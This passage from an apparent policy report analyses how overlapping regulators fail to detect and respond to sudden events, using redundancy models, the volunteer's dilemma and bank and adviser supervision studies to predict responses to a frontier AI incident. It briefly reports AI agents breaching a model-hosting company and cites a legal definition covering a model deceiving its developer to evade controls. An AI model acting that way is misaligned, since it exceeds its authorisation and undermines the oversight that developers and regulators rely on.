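# Coordination Failures Among Overlapping Regulators, and What They Predict for a Frontier AI Incident

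## How several regulators come to share one technology, and how that fails

A regulatory agency usually gets its powers from a statute that names an industry such as banking, a product such as food, or a kind of harm. A cross-cutting technology is used in so many sectors that no single regulator's remit covers it. Automated trading, the storage of personal data and online platforms all posed this problem before artificial intelligence did, and several agencies shared authority over each. Most of the available evidence on how authorities would handle a sudden accident or attack involving the most capable AI models comes from how those agencies behaved. The first live test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

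Legislatures divide authority among regulators along several lines, often more than one at a time. Division by sector is the most familiar. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of US finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. A futures contract on a security falls into both categories, and both agencies have claimed authority over it.

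Other statutes divide authority by type of harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank in the European Union that uses AI to score credit applicants. The bank is responsible for personal data under data-protection law and for its use of the system under the EU AI Act, and it must also obey financial-markets, consumer-credit and equality law. Evidence of bias in the scores could put it in breach of several of these laws at once.

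Levels of government and national borders divide authority further. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the laws that now cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California and New York each have a statute, although New York's legislators adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes violations of fundamental rights, which California's leaves out, so a malfunction can count as an incident under EU law but not under California's.

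### Shared regulatory space

Freeman and Rossi call the result "shared regulatory space". They prefer this to the older term "redundancy", which suggests duplication and groups together arrangements that fail in different ways. Two agencies may have essentially the same function, as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission do in US antitrust enforcement. Or they may have related roles in one larger scheme. Fifteen federal agencies play some part in American food safety; the Food and Drug Administration covers most foods, and the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. Agencies with different missions may also have to work in the same place. Along the US border, customs and immigration officers patrol land that park, forest and wildlife agencies manage for other purposes. Finally, some projects, such as a power line across federal land, may require approval from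 numerous agencies, any one of which can block them.

Official American usage differs slightly. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, defines overlap as several agencies or programmes having similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. That definition suits spending programmes, but a narrower one works better for enforcement: two or more agencies having authority over the same conduct.

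Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations of why Congress keeps creating such arrangements, without choosing among them. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to have a share of any new power. Members can then claim credit for decisions that please their constituents and blame the agencies they do not oversee when things go wrong. More charitably, legislators may want the expertise of several agencies, or may hope that two regulators will be harder for an industry to capture than one.

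Shared authority can also be the only arrangement that lawmakers can agree on, as Freeman and Rossi show with a bargaining model from the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. In the example, the House, the Senate and the President must agree on a vehicle emissions policy that varies in two dimensions: how strictly it protects the environment and how much it protects established firms. Each has an ideal point and will accept any outcome closer to it than the status quo. A circle centred on each ideal point and passing through the status quo encloses the outcomes that party would accept, and the area inside all three circles is the zone of agreement. An environmental agency with sole authority would choose a policy outside the zone on one side, and a transport agency would choose one outside it on the other. If both have authority, they must settle somewhere on the line between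 their preferred policies, and part of that line runs through the zone, so the lawmakers give power to both. The model explains why they would take this gamble, but Freeman and Rossi point out that it does not predict that the agencies will settle inside the zone.

Finally, much shared regulatory space arises by accident. Over decades, Congress adds new powers on top of old ones, and courts then reinterpret them. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, and the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over vehicle emissions came to overlap with another agency's authority over fuel economy. This explanation seems to fit AI best, since most of the laws in the credit-scoring example were passed before anyone had such systems in mind. That is mildly encouraging, because Freeman and Rossi expect legislators to resist coordination where they divided authority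 to serve their constituents, but to be more willing to support it where nobody intended the division.

### Why merging agencies seldom removes the problem

Freeman and Rossi accept that merging agencies sometimes solves the problems caused by divided authority, but they doubt it as a general remedy, partly because it so rarely happens. Committees, agencies and interest groups all defend existing boundaries. The SEC and the CFTC stayed separate after the financial reform of 2010 despite proposals to combine them, and the food-safety act that soon followed left the division of federal authority largely unchanged. Presidents have more reason than Congress to consolidate agencies, but they cannot carry out a large reorganisation without legislation.

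Their other objection is that a merger may only move the coordination problem inside the new agency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined functions from more than forty agencies in a new Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug-trafficking investigations persisted, and government auditors found that the arrangements risked duplicating investigations and endangering officers. But the Drug Enforcement Administration had stayed outside the new department, so the example is better evidence that every merger leaves a boundary somewhere than that mergers fail internally. For a technology used in many sectors, that boundary matters more than internal disputes, because a single AI agency would still overlap with the banking supervisor at every bank that uses AI.

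A merger would also lose some advantages, including the protection each agency provides if the other fails. Freeman and Rossi point out that if the agency responsible for offshore drilling enforces its safety standards laxly, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still catch the violation. GAO likewise accepts that complex problems sometimes need several agencies, though it still finds cases to criticise. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) added 112 new matters and recommendations in 42 topic areas, some of which are simply ways to save money.

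### Five failures

Freeman and Rossi group the problems of shared regulatory authority under efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. Grouping them by what goes wrong is useful for analyzing a sudden event.

A jurisdictional gap is conduct that no agency has authority to supervise or to demand reports about. Gaps and overlaps can coexist. Critics of US financial regulation before 2010 complained both that it was duplicative and that it left certain nonbank institutions with no regulator.

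Inattention can look like a gap in authority from outside because no agency acts, but several agencies could act and each leaves it to the others. The law professor Buzbee attributes this to incentives. Regulators who share a problem are unlikely to be blamed for a bad status quo, and one who steps forward cannot control the others, whose actions may make the effort useless. Another legal scholar, Jason Marisam, whom Freeman and Rossi cite, argues that abdication is the most common result when agencies hold duplicate powers. Formal models give more exact conditions for it. A gap needs new legislation, while inattention may need only a decision about which agency must use the power it already has.

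Duplicated inquiry means that several agencies separately investigate the same conduct and each demands its own evidence, so the company answers the same question many times. When agencies make conflicting demands, the company cannot satisfy all of them, however many staff it adds. For example, one authority might tell a company to wipe and rebuild its compromised servers while another tells it to preserve them untouched as evidence.

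The remaining failure is that information one agency holds doesn't reach another that needs it. A Coast Guard inspector may find a fault on the rig, but the finding is of little use if the report never reaches the agency that can order repairs.

Gaps, inattention and stranded information harm detection because they do much of their damage before anyone recognises that something is wrong. Gaps and stranded information also harm the response. An agency that cannot demand reports about some conduct often cannot give orders about it either, and an agency that lacks the facts will give its orders late. Duplicated inquiry and conflicting demands begin only after somebody has noticed the event, so they cannot delay detection, but they harm the response by occupying the people trying to contain the event. The same overlapping agencies may well neglect a problem before an event and duplicate each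 other's inquiries afterwards, because publicity gives each agency a reason to investigate a problem that nobody previously got credit for addressing.

### Four delays

To compare a market crash with a data breach one needs a common measure, and time is the most practical. Let t₀ be the start of an event, t₁ the moment when anyone notices it, t₂ the moment when an authority learns of it, t₃ the authority's first binding step, such as an order or a halt, and t₄ the publication of an authoritative account of the cause. Then:

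- detection delay = t₁ − t₀
- reporting delay = t₂ − t₁
- action delay = t₃ − t₁
- explanation delay = t₄ − t₀

The delays cannot be added together to get a total, because action delay is measured from detection and so normally includes the reporting delay. Reporting delay ends when any authority learns of the event, even one with no power to act. If a company tells the wrong agency and no other agency finds out, reporting delay will look short and action delay long.

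Public health has a tested precedent in the 7-1-7 target, which gives health authorities seven days from an outbreak's emergence to detect it as a suspected outbreak, allows one day from detection for notification, and sets a limit of seven days from notification for completing seven early response actions. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection was on time in 54% of them, notification in 71% and response in 49%, but only 27% met all three targets. Timing each stage separately shows where delays occur. In Liberia in 2024 and 2025, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, 98% of 134 events met the notification target and 59% met the response target, so a faster reporting rule would have made almost no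 difference there.

Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had caused the delays, and their answers are a rough check on how failures are sorted above. Poor information sharing, for instance between human and animal health services, accounted for two of the 41 obstacles to detection and one of the 56 obstacles to response. Trouble coordinating several agencies accounted for none of the obstacles to detection and four of those to response. These differences are in the expected direction but tiny, and the two causes together make up only ten of all 129 obstacles. Low awareness or suspicion of the disease among health workers accounted for twelve, all of them obstacles to detection. Outbreaks may understate the difficulty for AI, since health ministries at least know that they are responsible for epidemics. Coordination is more prominent in later research. 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7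 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), a summary of studies covering 1,680 outbreaks, lists gaps between agencies, sectors or levels of government among the causes of delay in Thailand, Zambia and South Sudan. Even so, divided authority does not explain every slow response.

Detection delay often has little to do with regulators. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's security-investigation business, found that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery in 2025, up from 11. Automated monitoring has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

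### Frontier AI incidents and near misses

In this report, a frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI models causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action. The definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Official definitions disagree on whether near misses count as incidents.

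The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. A "serious AI hazard" could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to the wording that the trade association techUK reproduces in *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. Such a hazard can be a circumstance, such as a flaw that nobody has yet triggered, whereas a near miss requires an event. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident centres on actual harm and omits near misses. Under California's definition, loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without causing harm if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially raises catastrophic risk.

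Older industries treat near misses as early warnings. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules use them as data for managing risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near-miss reporting among the design questions in its nine case studies of safety-critical industries. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. This absence creates its own jurisdictional gap. If an event falls below the reporting threshold (the level of harm at which a company must tell an authority) and no agency can otherwise demand a report, the company can delay reporting it indefinitely.

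### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Investigators write up a market crash or a data breach because it went wrong. When overlapping agencies divide the work without trouble, there is little to write up. Case records therefore contain detailed dates and mechanisms but no failure rate. The outbreak study by Bochner and colleagues has some of the same weakness, since the participating countries picked events that represented their main risks and had usable data.

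Statistical studies can avoid this by comparing many firms, some with one supervisor and some with several. But they measure routine supervision, in which an agency has time to inspect and a late answer may do little harm. Real emergencies and rehearsals both come closer to the speed of an AI incident. Participants in a rehearsal know something is about to happen, however, so rehearsals show little about how long detection would take.

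Counts of laws show what companies and agencies must do, but not whether they do it. Bochner and colleagues recall that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed the limits of two prominent public health preparedness indices, which relied on static measures of capacity and did not test how health systems perform under real conditions. Similar scorecards are now appearing in AI governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies six tests to a country's arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Four concern rules and channels, including whether reporting covers near misses. The other two concern conduct, and check for official records, published since 2024, of how authorities handled specific incidents, and for official responses to the incidents that public databases list for that country.

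## What theory predicts when several agencies could act

An extra agency with the same powers might catch what the others miss, or it might give every agency a reason to wait for another to act. Theorists have argued for both outcomes since the 1960s. Their models depend on conditions that one can check in a real incident, mainly where each agency gets its information and whether each can count on another to act.

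### The case for overlap

The best-known defence of overlap is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau begins by recalling an emergency landing after a rudder fault. The pilot had compensated by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy.

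A system can be more reliable than any of its parts, because its probability of failure falls exponentially as designers add redundant ones. Landau used this result, from the mathematician John von Neumann, to answer reformers of public administration, who usually treated duplication between offices as waste to remove. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the passage at length.

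Suppose three agencies each catch a certain kind of problem half the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Six such agencies would all miss it only 1.6% of the time, even though each still catches it only half the time.

The argument depends on the agencies failing independently. Suppose instead that all three learn of the problem only from the same company report, and that the report includes it half the time. All three will then miss the problem 50% of the time, and adding more agencies that rely on the same report would not lower that rate.

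Most real cases probably fall somewhere between. Suppose the report omits the problem in 20% of cases, and each agency catches it in 62.5% of the rest. Each agency alone still catches half of all problems, but three together miss 24% of them, and adding more agencies cannot bring that below 20%. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the probability of total failure below the probability of a failure with a common cause. Adding an agency that only rereads the same report therefore helps less than adding one with its own inspectors, complaints line or market data, which might reveal what the report omits.

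Redundancy can also expose errors that nobody could see without a comparison. Acquisition Talk, a blog on military procurement, gives the example of rocket launches. The US defence department was paying more than $400 million for an average launch, and it learned that this was too much only when a rival company, SpaceX, offered a much cheaper rocket. Two regulators who reach different conclusions about the same system may similarly expose each other's errors, provided they compare their findings.

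### When agencies rely on each other's effort

Unlike von Neumann's components, officials can reduce their effort because a backup exists. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) objected that earlier work had taken agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which agencies choose it. A political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies, whose aims may be opposed to the principal's, then choose their policies or levels of effort.

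In Ting's model, overlap can help a principal when the agencies do not share its aims. It helps less if even one agency has preferences close to the principal's. Several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each relies on the others. Overlap may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the job away from an agency that does it badly. The model therefore implies that overlap protects against a captured or hostile regulator, but that legislators should be wary of it where a committed agency already has the task.

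The economics working paper *Redundancy and Reliability* models a team in which each member chooses how carefully to monitor, and every new member leads all the others to relax. Adding a member lowers the chance of a system failure only if the elasticity of marginal monitoring cost with respect to a member's own chance of failure is greater than one. This means that as a member's chance of failure rises, the marginal cost of monitoring must fall by a larger percentage.

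A simple case shows how demanding that is. Suppose every check costs the same and halves the chance of missing a problem, no matter which agency runs it. The elasticity is then exactly one. Each agency counts the others' checks along with its own and stops when another halving is not worth the cost. Five agencies together therefore run only as many checks as one would alone, and overlap adds nothing. Overlap does help if an agency's own repeated checks yield less and less, perhaps because it keeps returning to the same records, while another agency can look elsewhere. Separate sources of information therefore keep free riding from cancelling the benefit of overlap, as well as making the agencies' errors independent.

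### The volunteer's dilemma

Responding to a problem differs from searching for one, because a single order or public warning may be enough. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. All the players benefit if at least one of them acts, but acting is burdensome, so each would rather somebody else did it. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everyone believes someone else will call.

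Let c be the burden on an agency of acting, which includes staff time, the risk of losing in court and the blame for a false alarm. Let b be the agency's benefit when the harm stops, whoever stops it. Assume that b is larger than c, so an agency on its own would always act. Suppose there are n agencies, and each stays out with probability q.

- An agency that acts receives b − c for certain.
- An agency that stays out receives b unless the other n − 1 agencies all stay out too, so it expects b(1 − q^(n−1)).

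If acting were clearly better, every agency would act, and each would then regret having paid. If staying out were clearly better, nobody would act, and each would regret that. The only equilibrium in which all the agencies behave alike is one where the two payoffs are equal, so that q^(n−1) = c/b. Nobody acts when all n agencies stay out, which happens with probability:

P(nobody acts) = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

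Public bodies do not toss coins, but the randomness is a fair description of a situation in which no agency can predict what the others will do. With c/b = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Number of agencies | A given agency acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 39% | 39% |
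| 10 | 13% | 26% | 38% | 36% |

The chance that nobody acts rises most when the first few agencies join, then levels off at c/b, here 30%, as more are added. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) shows the same levelling-off among passers-by who could rescue an injured person.

Whether any agency acts depends more on the ratio of the cost of acting to the benefit (c/b) than on the number of agencies. With five agencies, the chance that none acts is 6% if c/b is 0.1 and 76% if it is 0.8. The ratio seems high for an ambiguous early sign, where a false alarm is likely and the gain uncertain, and low for an obvious disaster.

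With five agencies, duplicated inquiry is more likely than inaction (see the last column of the table), even though no agency in the game wants to duplicate another's work. The agencies' inability to predict each other is enough to explain both outcomes.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

These figures depend on the agencies being equal, deciding at the same time and having no assigned lead, and on one agency's action being certain to work. They also depend on people behaving as the equilibrium predicts, which people in laboratory experiments do only partly.

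*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested a range of group sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. Adding random noise to people's choices could explain this, since in a large group somebody is likely to act by mistake or on impulse. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises this literature and reports that experiments usually find that individual effort falls as groups grow, but not that the group's success falls.

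*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) used a setting closer to regulation. In its experiment, 252 students played a game in which one member of a group could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. Theory predicted that somebody would pay 75% of the time with two victims and 58% with five. Each victim did pay less often in the larger group (24% of the time, compared with 47%), but the share of thefts in which somebody paid did not fall significantly. Independent choices at those rates would produce this result, with somebody paying about 72% of the time with two victims and 75% with five.

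So the 22% and 26% in the table are poor forecasts of how often a group of agencies will fail. The predicted decline in each agency's own effort has much better support.

**Unequal agencies.** In another version of the experiment, one victim could punish the thief for 25 units while the others had to pay 35. Groups learned to leave the punishing to the victim with the lower cost, and they recovered the money more often than groups whose members all faced the same cost. Groups of five victims took longer to learn this. Over the first 15 rounds, the low-cost victim acted 73% of the time in groups of five and 88% in groups of two, but in the last five of those rounds the rates were 84% and 90%. Przepiorka and Diekmann also describe an earlier field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses helped as often with another person present as when alone, while students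 helped less often when someone else was there.

If one agency is plainly best placed to act, overlap may therefore do little harm even without a formal rule. Banking or food safety may well meet that condition after decades of routine. In a new kind of incident, the agencies will have had no practice and may not agree on which of them is best placed.

**Agencies that can watch each other.** Suppose each agency can see whether another has acted and can keep waiting until one does. Every agency loses h for each hour the harm continues, and an agency that acts loses c. An agency will keep waiting only if the chance that another acts in the next hour, multiplied by c, makes up for h. With n agencies, the average wait until one acts is then (c/h) × (n − 1)/n. If c is ten times h, a single agency acts at once, while the average wait is five hours with two agencies, eight with five and nine with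 ten.

A faster-moving harm raises h and shortens the wait in proportion, so this version's predictions for fast incidents are not all bad. But it assumes that every agency can see the harm as it happens and can issue an order as soon as it decides to.

**A lead agency.** The game also has n equilibria, one for each agency, in which that agency acts for certain and all the others stay out, but nobody knows which applies. Diekmann found that only free communication between the players gave a definite answer to what a rational player should do. Appointing a lead agency to direct any response that involves several agencies settles the matter before an incident. Przepiorka and Diekmann note that this requires a legitimate authority to make the appointment. The lead agency must also gain more from acting than it loses. If it has a weak legal basis and no budget, it may still prefer to wait, and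 its appointment gives the others a good reason to stay out.

**Action that may not work.** According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, a larger group can do either better or worse when a volunteer's effort only raises the chance of success. Many emergencies are probably closer to this case than to the basic game. A warning may go unread or an order may come too late, so a second attempt has some value.

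### Too little action and too much

Buzbee argues in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) that regulators who share a problem escape blame for it. The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture, but regulators underuse their shared authority.

The laboratory experiments do not include blame, and a larger group does not reduce what each player stands to lose. If a sole agency would avoid blame worth b by acting, and several agencies would split that blame equally, each of n agencies has b/n at stake. With the cost of acting, c, still at 0.3b, two agencies both stay out 36% of the time and three all stay out 85% of the time. Four agencies never act, because the cost to each exceeds its 0.25b share of the blame. The reassuring experimental results may therefore not apply to agencies whose main motive is to avoid criticism. How evenly blame divides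 in practice is an empirical question, and a legislature can change the division by naming one responsible agency in advance.

Competition for credit has the opposite effect, since some agency is sure to act and then too many do. It would therefore produce both the benefits and the costs of overlap. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) notes benefits of redundancy, and Biber's *The More the Merrier* (2012), a reply to Freeman and Rossi, contrasts Gersen with Buzbee. Camacho and Glicksman's *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (2021) cites Gersen's article for the costs that overlap can add for regulators and companies.

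The volunteer's game can include credit for acting, worth r in total and shared equally among the agencies that act. More agencies join as long as each one's share exceeds c, the cost of acting. If c is 0.3b and r equals b, three agencies act where one would have been enough. Publicity raises r, so the model also allows for a rush of investigations once an event is public.

Competition between agencies can still be useful before an event. Biber cites work by Anne Joseph O'Connell on whether rival agencies might produce better counterterrorism intelligence, and Camacho and Glicksman credit her with showing how rivalry can keep agencies from groupthink. Having several agencies analyze the same threat costs some money, but rival orders to a company during an attack could delay containment.

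Biber doubts that there is a general answer to when agencies should overlap, because much depends on how they are related. Two agencies may collaborate on a joint rule or compete for the same job. One may lobby another, as US fish and wildlife agencies lobbied the federal energy regulator to consider the harm that dams do to fish. Or one may hold a veto over another, as the Fish and Wildlife Service effectively does over federal projects that threaten endangered species.

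An interest group that wants to block action only has to capture one agency if that agency holds a veto, but if either of two agencies can act alone, it has to capture both.

Biber also points out that scholars had concentrated on outside pressure from Congress, the White House and the courts rather than on what happens inside agencies. An agency of engineers may resist a task that an agency of lawyers would welcome, and officials with a strong sense of mission may ignore anything outside it. In the models, c and b represent all of this, but they differ between agencies and outsiders can hardly observe them. Because almost any outcome fits some choice of c and b, the models are more useful for predicting which arrangements will do better than for predicting how often any one of them will fail.

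### Why overlap and coordination are separate choices

Reformers often respond to overlap by asking agencies to coordinate. Camacho and Glicksman argue that this confuses overlap with coordination. They describe authority along three dimensions: how centralised it is, how far agencies' powers overlap, and whether agencies must coordinate or may act independently. A legislature can adjust each dimension separately, and can do so differently for each function, such as gathering information, setting standards or enforcing them. Under this definition, two agencies that regulate the same subject but perform different functions do not overlap.

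Camacho and Glicksman's main example is American banking. After the crash of 2008, legislators blamed overlap among regulators for duplicated work, inconsistent treatment and banks' habit of choosing the most lenient supervisor. In 2010 Congress created a council to coordinate the existing regulators but gave it no power to dictate to them. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (2019) argues that banks could shop for a lenient supervisor because the supervisors' authority was distinct rather than overlapping, so choosing one meant escaping the others, and that with more overlap, a stricter supervisor could have stepped in.

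In an emergency, the form of coordination matters more than the amount. Coordination can range from exchanging information to barring any agency from acting until all agree. Camacho and Glicksman warn that strict requirements, especially unanimity, raise the risk that government does nothing. Discussing the COVID-19 pandemic, they favour cooperation between equals for planning. For tasks that need speed, such as distributing tests or vaccines, they favour a hierarchy in which one body can direct the rest. They base this judgement on examples rather than measurement, but simple probability supports it.

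When several agencies can each act alone, they back each other up, but when all must agree, a failure by any one of them prevents action. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, which succeeds only 36.6% of the time. If five agencies must all approve an order and each would independently do so 90% of the time, the order goes through 59% of the time.

The effect on speed is even larger. Suppose each of five agencies takes four hours on average to decide, with independent and exponentially distributed times. If any one of them can act alone, the first will be ready after 48 minutes on average, but if all five must agree, they have to wait for the slowest, which takes about nine hours on average.

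One of Camacho and Glicksman's proposals fits less well with the arithmetic of detection. For food safety, they would centralise data collection, to save money and make tracing easier, and leave analysis to several agencies. Those agencies may draw different lessons from the same data, but they would all miss whatever the single collector failed to record. By the rule about common causes, adding more analysts would not fill those gaps.

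### Predictions to test against the record

If these arguments are right, detection should depend much more on the number of separate information sources than on the number of agencies. Adding an agency with its own data or inspectors should shorten detection delay. Adding agencies that all wait for the same company to report should shorten neither detection delay nor reporting delay. Evidence that detection gets faster when more agencies read the same filings would count against these arguments.

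Action delay should be shortest where one agency can act alone and everybody knows which one it is. It should be longer where several could act and none has the lead, and longest where several must agree. A fair test has to compare events of similar severity, because an obvious disaster raises the benefit of acting and speeds up every agency. If agencies with no assigned lead acted as fast as a designated one in comparable emergencies, the volunteer's dilemma would predict delay poorly. The explanation might be that one agency was so clearly best placed to act that nobody needed to designate it.

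When agencies neglect weak signals and then crowd in after publicity, their files can help show why they neglected the problem earlier. Agencies that depended on one incomplete report will have no record of the problem from before it became public, whereas agencies that were waiting for each other will have a dated warning on file and no sign that anyone acted on it.

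## Statistical studies of firms with more than one supervisor

An ideal test of these predictions would randomly assign similar firms to one supervisor or several, then measure how long each group's problems took to come to light, but nobody has run that experiment. Comparing existing firms is less reliable because many choose their supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators had questioned its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. Any later difference in its treatment could reflect the kind of company it was as much as its new supervisor's habits. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which a law determined who supervised a firm.

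### The same bank under two examiners

State-chartered American banks come closest to an ideal comparison of supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a rotation that grew out of a 1994 law, in which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same bank. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of its system, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The turns alternate every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (extreme concern), which covers six areas, including capital and management. A bank's health should not rise and fall with the rotation, so ratings that do reveal a difference between the examiners.

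Banks' grades varied with which supervisor examined them. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal decisions. Replacing a state examiner with a federal one worsened a bank's grade by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own grades. The gap was widest in the grades for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

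During federal examiners' turns, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, although their lending grew no more slowly. Some of these changes began two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so banks seem to have prepared for examinations they knew were coming.

A gap between state and federal examiners' grades could mean that the state examiners were too lenient or that the federal ones were too strict. States with larger gaps had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold off troubled banks' assets there at steeper discounts. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank". The failure rates are better evidence than this figure, because a problem bank is defined by a grade of 4 or 5, and the same examiners give those grades. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap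 as a sign of delayed correction, but acknowledge that lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random.

They tested three explanations for the leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** The gap was about 50% wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were probably in most need of correction.
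- **Lack of resources.** States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, graded more like the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.
- **Capture by the banks.** General measures of corruption in a state did not predict leniency. Nor were examiners more lenient in states where more of them later found jobs in finance. If anything they were stricter.

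The evidence against capture is weaker than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues also use the rate at which examiners move into finance to measure examiners' ability. Able examiners may get more job offers, but examiners hoping for an offer may go easy on banks. Because the rate reflects both effects, it could hide either of them.

The first two explanations imply different delays. A poorly trained examiner may fail to recognise a problem, which lengthens detection delay, while an examiner worried about local jobs may recognise it but hold back, which lengthens action delay. Grades alone do not show which delay occurred. But unemployment had the largest effect of the factors Agarwal and colleagues tested, so reluctance to act probably matters at least as much as failure to recognise problems.

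The start of the rota also provides a rough test of overlap. Before it, state and federal examiners both supervised these banks every year. Once they began taking turns, the banks' grades improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Supervision had therefore been stricter when both agencies examined the banks every year. This is some evidence against free riding, since agencies that relaxed because of each other's presence should have been more lenient during that period. However, the stricter examiner came half as often under the rota, and that alone could explain the change.

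Parallel supervision does not guarantee strictness either. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC both supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed correction caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight.

### Advisers who changed supervisor

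In the next study, firms changed supervisors, while the number of supervisors hardly changed. The financial reform of 2010 moved investment advisory firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, starting in January 2012, but kept the rules the same. Congress wanted to free the SEC to supervise hedge funds and reused a size limit from a 1996 law, so the firms' conduct played no part in the decision. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC, following almost 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014.

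In an average year, 1.07% of these advisers received at least one complaint from a client. After the move, the rate for advisers at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, which is 30–40% of the average. The share of advisers receiving complaints fell across the whole sample as the financial crisis receded, from 1.69% in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, so the estimate measures how much the gap between the two groups widened. The result was similar when Charoenwong and colleagues compared the transferred firms only with firms of the same size in New York and Wyoming, which the law had left with the SEC. Complaints claiming damages of at least $100,000 rose by 55% of their usual rate.

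In a conference discussion of the paper, Reuter (2018) pointed out that the choice of regulator could change how often people detect misconduct and how often they wrongly suspect it. If state regulators were better at finding misconduct or encouraging clients to come forward, complaints would rise even though advisers behaved no worse.

But Charoenwong and colleagues found that the rise was larger where state regulators were weaker, the opposite of what we would expect in that case. It was larger in states with fewer regulatory staff per adviser, and mostly absent in the quarter of states whose regulators' budgets had grown the most. It was concentrated among advisers working more than 50 miles from the state regulator, and was larger for those with past complaints or few local competitors. Firms serving mainly less wealthy clients accounted for nearly all of the rise, so it is unlikely that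 the cause was sophisticated investors becoming more watchful. State regulators also seemed about 3.5 percentage points less likely than the SEC to take action against an adviser after a complaint, although this estimate is only weakly significant.

About 87% of the advisers were also registered as brokers, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body whose powers the reform did not change, supervised them in that role. Complaints that advisers had breached their duty to put clients first rose significantly, but complaints about churning, in which brokers trade excessively to generate commissions, did not. So having a second regulator apparently did not make up for weaker supervision of conduct outside that regulator's remit.

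Charoenwong and colleagues acknowledge that the reform changed the SEC's workload as well as the states', so part of the divergence could come from better supervision of the firms that stayed with the SEC. Because the reform replaced one supervisor with another, the study cannot show whether adding a supervisor would have helped.

### What fragmented rule-making costs a firm

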